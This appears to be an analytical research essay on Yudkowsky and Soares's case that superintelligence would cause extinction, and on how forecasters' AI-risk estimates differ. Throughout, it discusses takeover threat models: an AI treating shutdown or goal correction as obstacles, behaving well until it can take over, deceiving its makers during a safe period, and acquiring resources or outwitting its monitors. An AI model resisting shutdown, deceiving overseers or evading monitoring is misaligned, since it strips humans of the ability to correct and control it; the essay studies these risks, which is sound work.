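Yudkowsky and Soares also hold that nobody gets a second attempt, which is their main reason for thinking that an AI's makers won't correct its goals in time.

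### Where the goals come from

MIRI's *The Problem*, an essay written independently of the book, defends the first step by arguing that solving problems over long periods is essentially the same as goal-oriented behaviour. A system that has to finish a big engineering project while events keep upsetting its plans must be good at finding ways round obstacles, and must keep looking for them. The chess program Stockfish does this on a board without any feelings about winning. For a system like that, people who try to change its goal or switch it off are also obstacles.

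The second step depends on a difference between prediction and steering. Suppose an AI thinks there is an 80% chance that the sky will be blue. If its trainers reward it in proportion to the probability it gave the right answer, it should announce 100%, which earns 0.8 on average, compared with 0.68 for an honest 80%. If they use the logarithm of that probability, the average score for announcing a probability *q* is

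0.8 ln *q* + 0.2 ln(1 − *q*)

This is highest when *q* is 0.8. The honest answer of 80% scores −0.50, and an overconfident 95% scores −0.64. So trainers can push a model towards accurate beliefs by checking its predictions against what happens, and good predictors end up agreeing with each other.

Steering can't be scored this way, since two equally skilled generals can fight on opposite sides. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern implies, roughly, that any efficient agent acts as if it had a set of probabilities and a utility function, which describes how it trades outcomes off against one another. We can check the probabilities against what happens, but not the utilities.

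Many different goals produce the good behaviour that trainers reward. MIRI's example is natural selection, which favoured only the passing on of genes and left people with a taste for sugar and fat. That taste was a decent guide to nutrition until people invented junk food. Soares had used contraception to make the same point to Carlsmith, who wasn't very impressed, because no one was checking for wrong goals during evolution and redesigning the process to prevent them. That criticism of the analogy seems right. MIRI's better argument is that training and testing act on behaviour, so developers may be unable to distinguish a model that shares their aims from one that behaves well until it has a chance to take over.

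### Why it would win

In *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they are confident about the outcome of a conflict with a superintelligence but vague about how it would go. They compare it to a chess game against Stockfish. Nobody can predict Stockfish's next move without playing chess as well as it does, but anyone can predict that it will win.

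MIRI suggests imagining, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times as fast as people and so do almost two centuries of thinking every week. MIRI concedes that waiting for experiments, the bottleneck Thorstad raised, would keep their technology from advancing 10,000 times as fast. But space probe designers already get by with few tests by planning carefully and running simulations, and a very fast mind could do the same on every project. It would probably also prefer tiny machines or engineered microbes, which are quicker to build and test than factories.

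People would die because the AI had other uses for their air, water and sunlight, or because they might build a second superintelligence to compete with it. Waste heat from its industry could also make the planet uninhabitable. An economist might object that even a far superior producer gains from trade with a weaker one. MIRI answers that this argument fails when one side gains more by taking over than by trading, as it did for horses after cars arrived.

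### What the "if" does

Yudkowsky and Soares claim that humanity would almost certainly go extinct if anyone built a superintelligence by roughly current methods. Their book doesn't estimate how likely it is that someone will build one, so the argument has no timeline step and depends entirely on the alignment step and the steps after it.

Someone who thinks superintelligence is far off can therefore accept the whole argument. If she gives S a 5% chance in the next 20 years and C a 95% chance given S, she estimates the risk over that period at 4.75%, about the same as Carlsmith's 2021 estimate for the period to 2070. To refute the book, she would have to show that C is less likely given S.

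The date still matters indirectly, because the book's claim is conditional on current methods. Carlsmith asked Soares how his numbers would change if AGI came after 2070, and Soares said the odds would be much better. A superintelligence built in 2090 by people who understood how AI goals form would fall outside the book's claim. Someone who doubts that superintelligence will come soon may therefore be predicting that the book's condition will never be met.

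MIRI does publish an estimate of extinction risk that accounts for the chance that nobody builds a superintelligence, though it is easy to mistake for one that assumes somebody does. Its research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" if there is no aggressive policy response soon. Since a superintelligence would have to exist to cause this, they must also think there is at least about a 90% chance that somebody builds one if governments don't intervene. MIRI adds that it would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away.

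In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, part of the book's supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why they won't be more precise about timing. They note that the physicist Leo Szilard could warn the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939 but couldn't have told it that the first bomb would be ready in six years. They also give examples of forecasts that went wrong. The forecast on the site Metaculus for the first truly general AI moved from 2049 in 2021 to 2037 in 2022 and 2033 in 2023. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI reached it in July 2025.

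These examples are good evidence against being sure that there is plenty of time, but the case for acting now still needs a timeline. If a treaty would take ten years to negotiate, it matters a lot whether the chance of superintelligence within those ten years is 0.1% or 20%. Yudkowsky and Soares need readers to accept only that the chance is too high to ignore, which is a much weaker claim about timing than Beckstead's or Cotra's.

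### Soares on Carlsmith's weaker systems

Four years before the book, Soares (2021) estimated a timeline in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, a reply to the three-step version of Carlsmith's argument, which starts from APS systems.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| APS systems become feasible | 65% | 85% |
| Aligning them is much harder than building attractive misaligned ones | 35% | 95% |
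| Deployed misaligned systems cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| Product | 5% | 77% |

The timelines matter little here. Combining Soares's 85% with Carlsmith's later steps gives a risk of 6%, while combining Carlsmith's 65% with Soares's later steps gives 59%. Soares thought his total of 77% was somewhat too low, partly because it left out catastrophes that didn't fit the three steps.

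Soares said he would use his own concept of worrying AI, so these estimates aren't quite about APS systems. He meant systems capable of "long and deep cognitive chains" that give access to what he called the Scary Stuff. When Carlsmith asked what that was, Soares listed nanotechnology, biotechnology, unlimited hacking, direct manipulation of human minds and unknown tricks of physics. He admitted that using a different concept might explain some of the disagreement, particularly at the third step, where he was picturing more dangerous machines than Carlsmith.

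Starting from superintelligence instead of APS systems changes Soares's estimate less than it would most people's. It removes the 85% factor, leaving 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, which is close to the book's near certainty. Soares also expected little time between the weaker systems and the stronger ones. He thought few AIs could do a trillion dollars of damage but not kill everyone, and that development might go "straight past" that range in a weekend. If nearly every future with APS systems soon contains a superintelligence as well, the risk given one is nearly the same as the risk given the other.

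Someone who expects a slower transition can't treat the risk given APS systems and the risk given superintelligence as the same. If APS systems lead to superintelligence half the time and are harmless otherwise, a 90% risk given superintelligence becomes a 45% risk given APS systems. A reader could therefore agree with the book and still find Soares's 2021 numbers much too high. Carlsmith expected researchers to work with APS systems for years and learn from it, so for him the slower transition also lowers the risk given superintelligence.

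Soares shared Yudkowsky's worry about the multiple-stage fallacy. He tested himself for it by assigning probabilities of 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100% to Carlsmith's six premises. The result was 69%, lower than his three-step answer. He also suggested breaking down survival in the same way. Suppose survival requires at least 20 years to prepare, an easy alignment problem and a competent research culture. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which weren't his own estimates, would then give humanity a 22.5% chance of surviving. Carlsmith replied that people might survive without meeting all three conditions, which is a serious problem for that particular list.

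The conditional form shortens the book's list of steps but doesn't eliminate it. Four steps at 95% each give a combined probability of 81%, so a claim of near certainty needs each step at about 99%. Soares would reply that the steps aren't independent, because whatever makes the early ones true makes the later ones more likely. That may hold for steps one, three and four, which all follow from extreme competence at reaching goals. The second step is different, because an AI could be extremely competent and have the goals its makers intended, and no definition of superintelligence excludes that.

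### Intelligence and power

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor find superintelligence too vague to reason with. As in their argument about AGI, they think the danger comes from power, and that intelligence is a poor guide to how powerful something is. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but are far more powerful, because they have better tools and more knowledge, and they will have AI tools as well. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that many real tasks are like chess, where fast computation lets machines far outperform people.

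Patel (2026) puts the complaint more bluntly in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, arguing that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. That definition is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares mean by steering, so they need an answer to the objection.

One answer is to compare agents that start from the same position. We don't judge a chess player's skill by games she began with an extra queen, and Stalin in 1945 had an army, a secret police and control of half of Europe. If starting positions are equal, steering can measure skill again. But then the definition doesn't imply that a superintelligence would defeat humanity, because people would start with armies and it would not. Yudkowsky and Soares would need a separate argument that it would win. They could instead define superintelligence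 by power, which would make its victory true by definition, but then it would be open to doubt whether anyone could build such a system by current methods.

Soares told Carlsmith that an AI with an internet connection could get money anonymously and hire people to do physical work, such as making RNA, without meeting them. MIRI adds that companies want AI to have a big effect on the world, so they give it the access it needs. An AI buried underground without a network would be safe but useless. Narayanan and Kapoor want something between isolation and full access, with limited permissions, monitoring and fail-safes. That may work well for systems that people can understand, but it is less convincing for a system that is better than its monitors at nearly everything, unless the monitors include other AIs that people have good reason to trust.

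The definition also doesn't clearly distinguish outperforming any individual human from outperforming humans working together. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the AI with *any* human, whereas Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* requires intellectual feats that no human "or even collection of humans" can perform. An AI could outdo every individual strategist and still lose to a few governments working together. The claim that everyone dies requires an AI that meets the higher, collective standard, or one that meets the individual standard and has a short path to the collective one.

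AI may also progress unevenly across abilities instead of crossing a single threshold. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that excellent performance on one type of task doesn't show broad ability elsewhere, and that strange errors don't by themselves rule out outstanding general intelligence. An AI might therefore be far better than people at biology but poor at office politics, and whether it could win a conflict with them would depend on which of these abilities the conflict required.

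The vagueness of "superintelligence" is a bigger problem for predicting when it will arrive than for the book's argument, which needs only that some range of capability is clearly deadly. Similarly, "Anyone who falls from a great height onto rock will die" is a useful warning even though "great" has no exact meaning. Patel thinks automated firms outcompeting everyone else in ordinary capitalist ways are a better picture than one AI that outthinks the world. As one of his readers pointed out, that shouldn't reassure anyone, since MIRI's nation of fast scientists is also a collective.

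### Whether lessons from weaker AI carry over

In a passage reproduced in *A non review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the future into Before, when the AI can't kill everyone or resist correction, and After, when it could if it preferred to. Researchers can recover from mistakes only in the first period, and whatever they did then has to keep working in the second.

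The main objection, discussed at length in the LessWrong thread on *The Problem*, is that engineers routinely apply results from safe conditions to dangerous ones. One participant thought that three years with AIs of roughly human level would make takeover look about three times less likely. Applying that factor to Soares's 90% gives about 30%.

A defender of the essay denied that slow progress removes the problem, and compared AI to a dragon growing up in a city. Slow growth gives the city more practice with a small dragon, but what it learns must still work the first time on one that can burn the city down. A critic answered that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He argued that the defender had to show which differences in conditions would make the safety methods fail, not just that conditions would differ. The defender then imagined two dozen relevant changes between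 the safe period and the dangerous one. If researchers saw early signs of twelve and predicted another six, they would still miss six.

The dragon example shows that there is a first critical try, which the critic accepted, but not that the try will probably fail. That depends less on the number of surprises than on whether any of them is fatal, and an invented count of two dozen can't settle it. The strongest consideration in the book's favor is that an AI with bad goals, unlike machines shipped to Australia, has a reason to make the safe period misleading. If weaker AIs don't yet deceive their makers, or get caught when they try, several years of practice should help a lot.

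Practice helps only if people respond to what they see. In *Will there be warning shots?*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that AIs may never do anything unambiguously alarming while they are still too weak to be dangerous, and that small escapes will soon stop being news. In 2021 Soares expected society to waste any warning it got, and pointed out that a pandemic costing some ten trillion dollars hadn't ended risky research on viruses. Carlsmith gave nuclear power as a counterexample, since much smaller accidents there caused a huge backlash. The Claude break-ins of 2026 show that systems short of superintelligence do fail in public, and that companies investigate. But development continued afterwards, which fits the worry in the book.

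### Danger below the threshold

An argument that starts from superintelligence leaves out every catastrophe caused by a weaker system, such as a misused hacking system, many moderately capable AIs that gradually take over the economy, or an APS system that succeeds by luck. Carlsmith told Soares that it was harder to tell stories of takeover by persuasion, economic productivity or conventional weapons than by nanotechnology, especially if the AI's hacking ability was limited. That difficulty doesn't rule out the other routes, and several of them don't require superintelligence.

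This residual risk doesn't count against the book's conditional, which can be true however dangerous weaker systems are. But it affects what happens if people take the book's advice. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures. Without a ban, 50 of them get a superintelligence and 45 of those end in extinction, while weaker AI causes a catastrophe in 2 of the other 50. With a perfect ban, none of the 100 gets a superintelligence, and if weaker AI is as dangerous as before, it causes a catastrophe in 4 of them. The ban cuts the total from 47 to 4, which is a large improvement, but all of the remaining risk comes from systems the argument doesn't cover. The 4 might be too low, since people would spend longer with AI just under the threshold.

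### What a ban would have to define

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for it. The researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed it. An accompanying note describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The note lists concerns ranging from economic obsolescence and the loss of civil liberties to extinction, so people could sign the statement without accepting a figure close to the book's 95%.

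This wording is clear enough for a petition but would be hard to enforce. An inspector can't wait for an AI to outperform everyone at nearly everything and then order its makers to stop, because by the book's argument that would be too late. MIRI accepts this. It says nobody can reliably predict the point of no return, and it proposes tracking the relevant hardware and confining advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites. Although the argument starts from superintelligence, a law based on it has to cover many less capable systems, as these rules would, and its supporters would have to justify restricting AI that may be harmless.

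The word "superintelligence" is also becoming less precise. Some people now use it for AI that beats most humans at particular tasks, such as parts of programming, even if it is unreliable at others. Superintelligence in that sense already exists and has not killed everyone. This doesn't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, who were writing about a different kind of AI, but it makes "ban superintelligence" a risky phrase to put in a bill. A drafter would do better to specify the capabilities, or the amount of computing power, that the law is meant to cover.

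## The same forecasters asked about different systems

Two authors' risk estimates can differ because they start from different systems or because one author is more worried than the other. Soares gave a far higher risk than Carlsmith, but he was also picturing more dangerous machines. To separate these causes, researchers have to ask the same people about more than one kind of system. A few projects have done this, though mainly to collect the forecasts.

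### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's premises

The Future Fund started one such project in 2022. Open Philanthropy took it over after FTX collapsed and gave a $231,000 contract to Good Judgment Inc., a company that employs "superforecasters", people with strong records of predicting events. The superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's report, gave probabilities for his six premises about APS systems, and answered separate questions about AGI.

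Twenty-one superforecasters each worked through the premises on their own in September 2022. Good Judgment classed ten of them as AI experts. It then posted the questions on a platform where the forecasters could challenge one another, and other superforecasters joined in. The last round of updates was in May 2023, and the final figures are the medians of everyone's latest forecasts.

| Premise, by 2070 and given the earlier ones | September 2022, working alone | May 2023, after discussion |
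|---|---|---|
| APS systems become feasible | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment is much harder than building attractive misaligned systems | 50% | 58% |
| Failures do over $1 trillion of damage | 30% | 25% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 13.5% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 76.5% | 40% |
| Median of the stated totals | 0.3% | 1% |
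| Product of the six medians | 0.9% | 0.2% |

By May 2023 the group was more pessimistic than Carlsmith about his first three premises and much more optimistic about the last three.

The bottom two rows disagree: between the rounds, the stated total roughly tripled while the product of the medians fell to about a quarter of what it had been. This doesn't require anyone to have made a mistake, because the product of the medians can be higher or lower than the median of the products. Suppose three people answer two questions with 90% and 10%, 50% and 50%, and 10% and 90%. Their totals are 9%, 25% and 9%, so the median total is 9%, but the medians multiply to 25%. If they instead answer 100% and 20%, 20% and 100%, and 20% and 20%, the median total is 20%, but the medians multiply to 4%. The stated 1% is therefore the better summary of what the group believed about the whole chain.

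### From 1% to 6%

The median forecasts in the same project were a 12% chance of AGI by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Assuming AGI by 2070, the superforecasters gave a 6% chance that losing control of AGI would cause humanity's extinction or drastically curtail its future potential by 2200.

The forecasters' answers can be represented as 1,000 equally likely futures. APS systems become feasible by 2070 in 800 of them, and 10 of those 800 end in the catastrophe Carlsmith describes, so the risk given feasible APS systems is 1.25%. AGI exists by 2070 in 400 futures. If all 10 catastrophes happened in those 400, the risk given AGI would be 2.5%, so that is the most it can be. The forecasters' 6% estimate of that risk would require 24 catastrophes.

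The risk after arrival is almost five times as high for AGI as for APS systems, and the change of system can account for at most a doubling. The rest comes from a rise in the total risk, from 1% to at least 2.4%. The second figure is a minimum because the AGI questions leave out futures where AGI arrives after 2070 or never. A coherent group would have given the same total both times if the two sets of questions had differed only in the system they started from.

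Carlsmith noticed the gap at the timeline step too. He wrote that 80% for APS systems and 40% for AGI are technically compatible, since the thresholds differ, but he left open whether the difference in definition justifies such a large gap. Some of the gap may be unrelated to capability, because the APS premise is about whether such systems will be *feasible* by 2070, while the AGI question is about whether AGI will *exist*.

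| | APS chain | AGI questions |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of arrival | Feasible by 2070 | Exists by 2070 |
| Deadline for the catastrophe | 2070 | 2200 |
| Outcome | Power-seeking AI permanently disempowers nearly everyone, and that is an existential catastrophe | Extinction or a drastically curtailed future, through loss of control |
| Probabilities needed for the total | Six | Two |
| Risk given arrival | 1.25%, implied | 6%, stated |
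| Total | 1%, stated | 2.4%, implied |

### The later deadline and the broader outcome

If a system arrives in 2065, a catastrophe it causes counts in the APS chain only if it happens within five years, while the AGI question allows 135 years. Some evidence of how much this difference matters comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070, and a 3% chance by 2200.

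Tripling 2.5% gives 7.5%, so a later deadline could account for all of the remaining difference in the Good Judgment figures, but it may explain less than that. The XPT question didn't specify the cause of extinction, so part of the increase may reflect an extra century of pandemics and wars. The XPT experts' estimates also rose much less, from 6% to 7%.

The wording of the outcome could also account for the gap. Under Carlsmith's sixth premise, forecasters decide separately whether permanent disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe, and the superforecasters gave that only 40%. If they had given it 95%, as he did, and changed nothing else, their overall estimate would have risen from 1% to about 2.4%, which is the total their AGI answers imply. A forecaster who thinks disempowerment needn't ruin the future could still give a low answer to the AGI question, but that question doesn't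 isolate the issue, and a phrase like "loss of control" already makes the outcome sound bad. The AGI question also covers AI that does terminal damage without seeking power. Carlsmith regarded his sixth premise as largely a matter of ethics and was especially reluctant to defer to forecasters on it.

The later *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggests how much these two changes together can affect forecasts. Forecasters sceptical of the risk and those concerned about it were roughly 20 percentage points apart on existential catastrophe from AI. When the question instead covered a wider set of harms from AI over the next thousand years, including major population declines and very low well-being, the sceptics gave 30% and the concerned group 40%.

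### Six probabilities or two

The number of steps may also explain the difference. According to Yudkowsky's idea of the multiple-stage fallacy, six questions will produce a lower overall probability than two. Good Judgment's survey asked the reviewers whether multiplying their answers gave a very different probability from the one they would have given by estimating the catastrophe as a single question.

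Yudkowsky's worry that forecasters judge later stages by their initial beliefs could apply here. If misaligned AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, governments have probably handled things badly, so disempowerment should seem more likely than it does today. A forecaster who doesn't adjust for this counts the same optimism about governments twice.

His warning about middling answers could too. Suppose someone believes each of six steps is 95% likely, which makes the total 74%, but is unwilling to write anything above 80%. Her answers multiply to 26%. With only two questions, each covering three of the steps, her true estimate for each would be 86%. Capping both at 80% gives 64%, so the shorter format lowers her total much less.

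But the same reluctance to give extreme probabilities raises the total of someone whose probabilities are very low. One AI expert in Good Judgment's first round gave 0.1% to each of the last two premises and a total of about 0.00001%. If this expert had treated 5% as the lowest sensible answer, the total would have been about 0.025%, roughly 2,500 times higher. Since superforecasters were mostly sceptical about the later premises, it isn't obvious that avoiding extremes would have lowered their totals. Failing to imagine the earlier premises is a better explanation for their totals.

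The individual answers contain a little evidence. Most of the 21 stated a total close to the product of their own six answers, so they had probably just multiplied. A few did something else:

| Forecaster | Product of the six answers | Stated total |
|---|---|---|
| AI expert 4 | 0.007% | 5% |
| AI expert 9 | 0.4% | 15% |
| Non-expert 1 | 2.8% | 5% |
| Non-expert 6 | 16% | 12% |
| Non-expert 10 | 0.0002% | "20% or around 0%" |

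Non-expert 10's second figure fits the product, and the first may be a direct judgement. In four of these five rows, at least one stated total is higher than the product, sometimes hundreds of times higher. Lower estimates caused by the six steps would explain this, but a forecaster may also have included other routes to catastrophe in the overall figure or misread a premise. Expert 4 gave the last premise only 6%, perhaps because they thought disempowerment wouldn't be so bad or because they found the question confusing.

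The deadline, the outcome and the format could each account for much of the difference between 1% and 2.4%, and we can't tell from the data how much each contributes. The forecasters may also have been inconsistent, but we don't need to assume so, because the other explanations are more than big enough to account for the difference.

### Two readings of strategic awareness

One of the AI experts, number 10, answered every question about the premises twice, once for each of two definitions of "strategic awareness". Several of Carlsmith's earlier reviewers had complained that the phrase was unclear. The double answers were distorting the medians, so Carlsmith averaged each pair in the public spreadsheet.

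The averages still limit how far apart the two answers could have been. The average for the timeline step is 91.5%, and no probability can exceed 100%, so neither answer can have been below 83%. This forecaster was therefore confident on both readings that APS systems would become feasible by 2070, and the choice of reading moved the timeline step by at most 17 points. The average for incentives is 89%, so neither answer was below 78%.

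The fourth premise, about failures that do a trillion dollars of damage, averages 0.054% across the two answers. Neither answer can have been above about 0.11%, so the danger did not look serious under either reading, though one answer could still have been ten times the other. The average for alignment difficulty, 49%, is consistent with almost any pair of answers.

For this forecaster, the vagueness of the phrase can't explain much at the first step, and it didn't turn a sceptic into a pessimist later on. The definition may matter more to other people. A forecaster who thinks trillion-dollar failures are very unlikely whatever the AI is like has less reason to care how broad its model of the world is. Someone who puts the probability of such failures at 50% might react quite differently to a machine that understands what it would gain from power over people.

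This case is a good reason to ask forecasters who find a term ambiguous for a separate answer on each reading. A single answer doesn't show whether a forecaster chose one reading, chose the other, or gave a number in between. Averaging the two answers afterwards hides the difference between them, although Carlsmith needed one number per person to calculate his medians.

### Samotsvety's three kinds of system

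In 2022, Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Eli Lifland started with Misha Yagudin and Nuño Sempere, answered questions about three systems. Most of the eleven members who took part had at least read Carlsmith's report. For each question, the group dropped the highest and lowest answers and took the geometric mean of the odds, which gives extreme probabilities more influence than a median does. Because several members had ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI, Lifland also calculated the figures for the five who weren't highly engaged in it before joining the group.

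| Question | All eleven | The five | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAI by 2100, barring an earlier catastrophe | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
| AGI within 20 years | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring a catastrophe before APS systems | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |

The forecasts for TAI and AGI by 2100 are the easiest to compare, since they share a deadline. The group gave TAI 81% and AGI 73%, but the TAI question told people to assume no earlier catastrophe and the AGI question didn't. That assumption, rather than a lower bar for TAI, may explain the difference. If the group saw about a 10% chance of a disaster that would prevent either system from arriving, removing the assumption would lower the TAI forecast to 73%. A 10% chance is plausible, given that two members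 in a later round put the chance that AGI *ever* arrives at only 80 to 90% because something else might ruin civilisation first. The bar for TAI wasn't much lower anyway, as the group used the Future Fund's definition, under which AGI has to transform the world about as much as TAI does.

Comparing 25% with 38% is much less useful. The first figure covers only misaligned takeover by 2100 and isn't conditional on any particular system arriving. The second covers every existential catastrophe that AI causes, including deliberate misuse, has no stated deadline, and is conditional on AGI arriving by 2070. The gap between them therefore doesn't show that Samotsvety thought AGI about 50% more dangerous than APS systems.

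The two answers can still be roughly checked against each other. The chance of AGI by 2070 must lie between the group's 32% for the next 20 years and its 73% for 2100. Multiplying by 38% puts the risk from AGI that arrives by 2070 between 12% and 28%. The 25% for takeover falls inside that range, so the two answers are roughly consistent.

A few months later, nearly the same people forecast a different kind of AGI. Samotsvety (2023) used an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try hard to unmask the machine and its human competitors try hard to prove they are human. The machine has to do well against a person who is in the top 5% for general and specific knowledge and can consult experts. The eight forecasters gave this a 31% chance by 2030, 50% by 2041, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. In 2022, the group had given the earlier kind of AGI a 32% chance by late 2042.

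Samotsvety attributed this large change to more time spent thinking, less reliance on general base rates, and experience with the latest AI systems, rather than to the new definition. The new test also isn't clearly easier to pass. The group acknowledged that judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become extremely valuable, and it asked forecasters to apply the definition "in spirit". That instruction makes it even harder to know which system each forecaster had in mind.

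Both panels also estimated the risk if AGI is developed by 2070. Samotsvety said 38% and Good Judgment's superforecasters said 6%, a larger difference than any effect of the definition seen so far. Some of the difference arises because only Samotsvety's figure includes misuse, but even the five Samotsvety members with weaker ties to effective altruism gave 23%.

### AGI and TAI with the same outcome

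The survey after the XPT came closer to a fair test. Respondents estimated the probability of human extinction assuming AGI by 2070 and, separately, assuming TAI by 2070. The survey used the Future Fund's definition of AGI. TAI meant that world output in some year was more than 15% above its highest level in any earlier year, so a recovery from a slump wouldn't count.

| Median probability of extinction | By 2100, given AGI | By 2100, given TAI | By 2200, given AGI | By 2200, given TAI |
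|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (78) | 1% | 1% | 3% | 3% |
| Experts (23) | 6% | 3% | 7% | 5% |

The AGI and TAI questions here have the same deadlines, outcome and number of steps. The superforecasters' median answer was the same for both systems, though it tripled when the deadline moved from 2100 to 2200. But people who had just answered 1% for one system may have seen no reason to work out a new number for the next, and small round percentages are too coarse to show small differences.

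The experts' median estimate for 2100 halved when the assumption changed from AGI to TAI. Perhaps they associated TAI with a booming economy in which people still directed the AI, and AGI with a machine that might not need people. There were only 23 experts, so a few changed answers could move the median, and the size of the effect is very uncertain.

Comparing whole chains also requires the timeline steps. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters gave about a 1% chance by 2030 and 21% by 2050 that Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. When their forecasts of inputs such as spending and computing costs were put into Cotra's biological anchors model, it gave about a 3% chance by 2030 and 20% by 2050 that the computation for TAI would be attainable. The 2050 figures are almost the same, but this is partly a coincidence, since one is a direct guess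 about a philosopher's judgement and the other is a model output. All of these forecasts date from October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released.

### Panels in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public every month or so. In spring 2026 it asked about both AGI and AI's effect on society.

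The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) required AGI to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. Participants forecast when more than half the panel would agree that such AI exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it happens, a 25% chance of happening by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about a 20% chance by 2039.

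The panel rated AI's effect on society using a scale devised by Nate Silver. Experts on average gave a 24% probability that by 2040 AI would rank as a technology of the millennium, like agriculture, and 11% that it would rank even higher, alongside the rise of humans. Together, these give a 35% probability of an effect roughly as large as Karnofsky had in mind for TAI. The panel therefore thought a transformation considerably more likely than AGI by about 2040.

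Karnofsky would have expected that order, since he thought AI could transform the world without matching people at everything. But the 35% is an average and the 20% comes from medians, and a minority of high estimates can raise an average without affecting a median. The AGI event also doesn't count until half the panel agrees that it has happened, and experts can be slow to agree even about things that already exist.

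LEAP's next survey kept the outcome and its date fixed but varied how capable AI becomes by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability that AI causes a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years.

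| Catastrophe by | Slow progress to 2030 | Rapid progress to 2030 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

This is the clearest evidence from a single panel that the kind of AI changes the later probabilities. It also shows that forecasters can respond to descriptions of AI systems, which a critic might doubt because the XPT superforecasters gave the same answer for AGI and TAI. But the slow and rapid scenarios are much further apart than AGI and TAI are.

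The 2% for slow progress covers more than the risk from weak AI, because the scenarios describe AI only as of 2030 and developers may still build a superintelligence later, for example in 2060. The 0.08% by 2030 is closer to an estimate of the risk from weak AI alone, since stronger systems have no time to arrive. The scenarios differ in speed as well as capability, and forecasters often mentioned that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt. The outcome also differs from an existential catastrophe, because humanity might recover from a disaster that kills 10% of people, and AI could permanently disempower everyone without killing many of them.

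In a chain of probabilities, the 10% here should be multiplied by the probability of the rapid scenario, not by the earlier survey's 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Most of the futures in that 80% don't have AI by 2030 that matches the best humans at everything, including physical work.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

A proper test would change only the starting concept. Researchers could randomly assign forecasters from one panel to start with APS systems or with AGI, and give both groups the same deadline, description of the catastrophe, number of steps and definition of arrival. If one group judges when a system will be feasible and the other when it will exist, the result will be as hard to interpret as Good Judgment's.

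Both groups would also have to estimate the risk in futures where their system doesn't arrive. Good Judgment didn't ask for this in its AGI questions, so 2.4% is only a minimum for the total risk. With this estimate, the researchers could calculate each person's total. If people are coherent, the totals should have about the same distribution in both groups, although the timeline and the risk after arrival will differ. A persistent difference in totals would mean that merely naming another system had changed how dangerous the future seemed.

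The researchers could vary the deadline and the format too, to measure the effect of each. Two systems, two deadlines and two formats make eight versions of the questionnaire. With only Good Judgment's first 21 forecasters, each version would have fewer than three people. Their stated totals ran from effectively zero to as much as 20%, so chance alone could easily produce estimates as far apart as 1% and 2.4%. The 2,778 researchers who answered Grace's 2023 survey would provide almost 350 per version, though few of them have a forecasting record.

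After giving their first answers, participants could also answer for the other system. This would show whether each person's answers are consistent, which a comparison between groups can't show. Keeping the first answers separate would prevent people's wish to look consistent from biasing the main result. The researchers should multiply each person's probabilities together before taking any median.

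Researchers would also need to check what participants thought the terms meant, for instance by having each participant classify a few borderline systems before forecasting.
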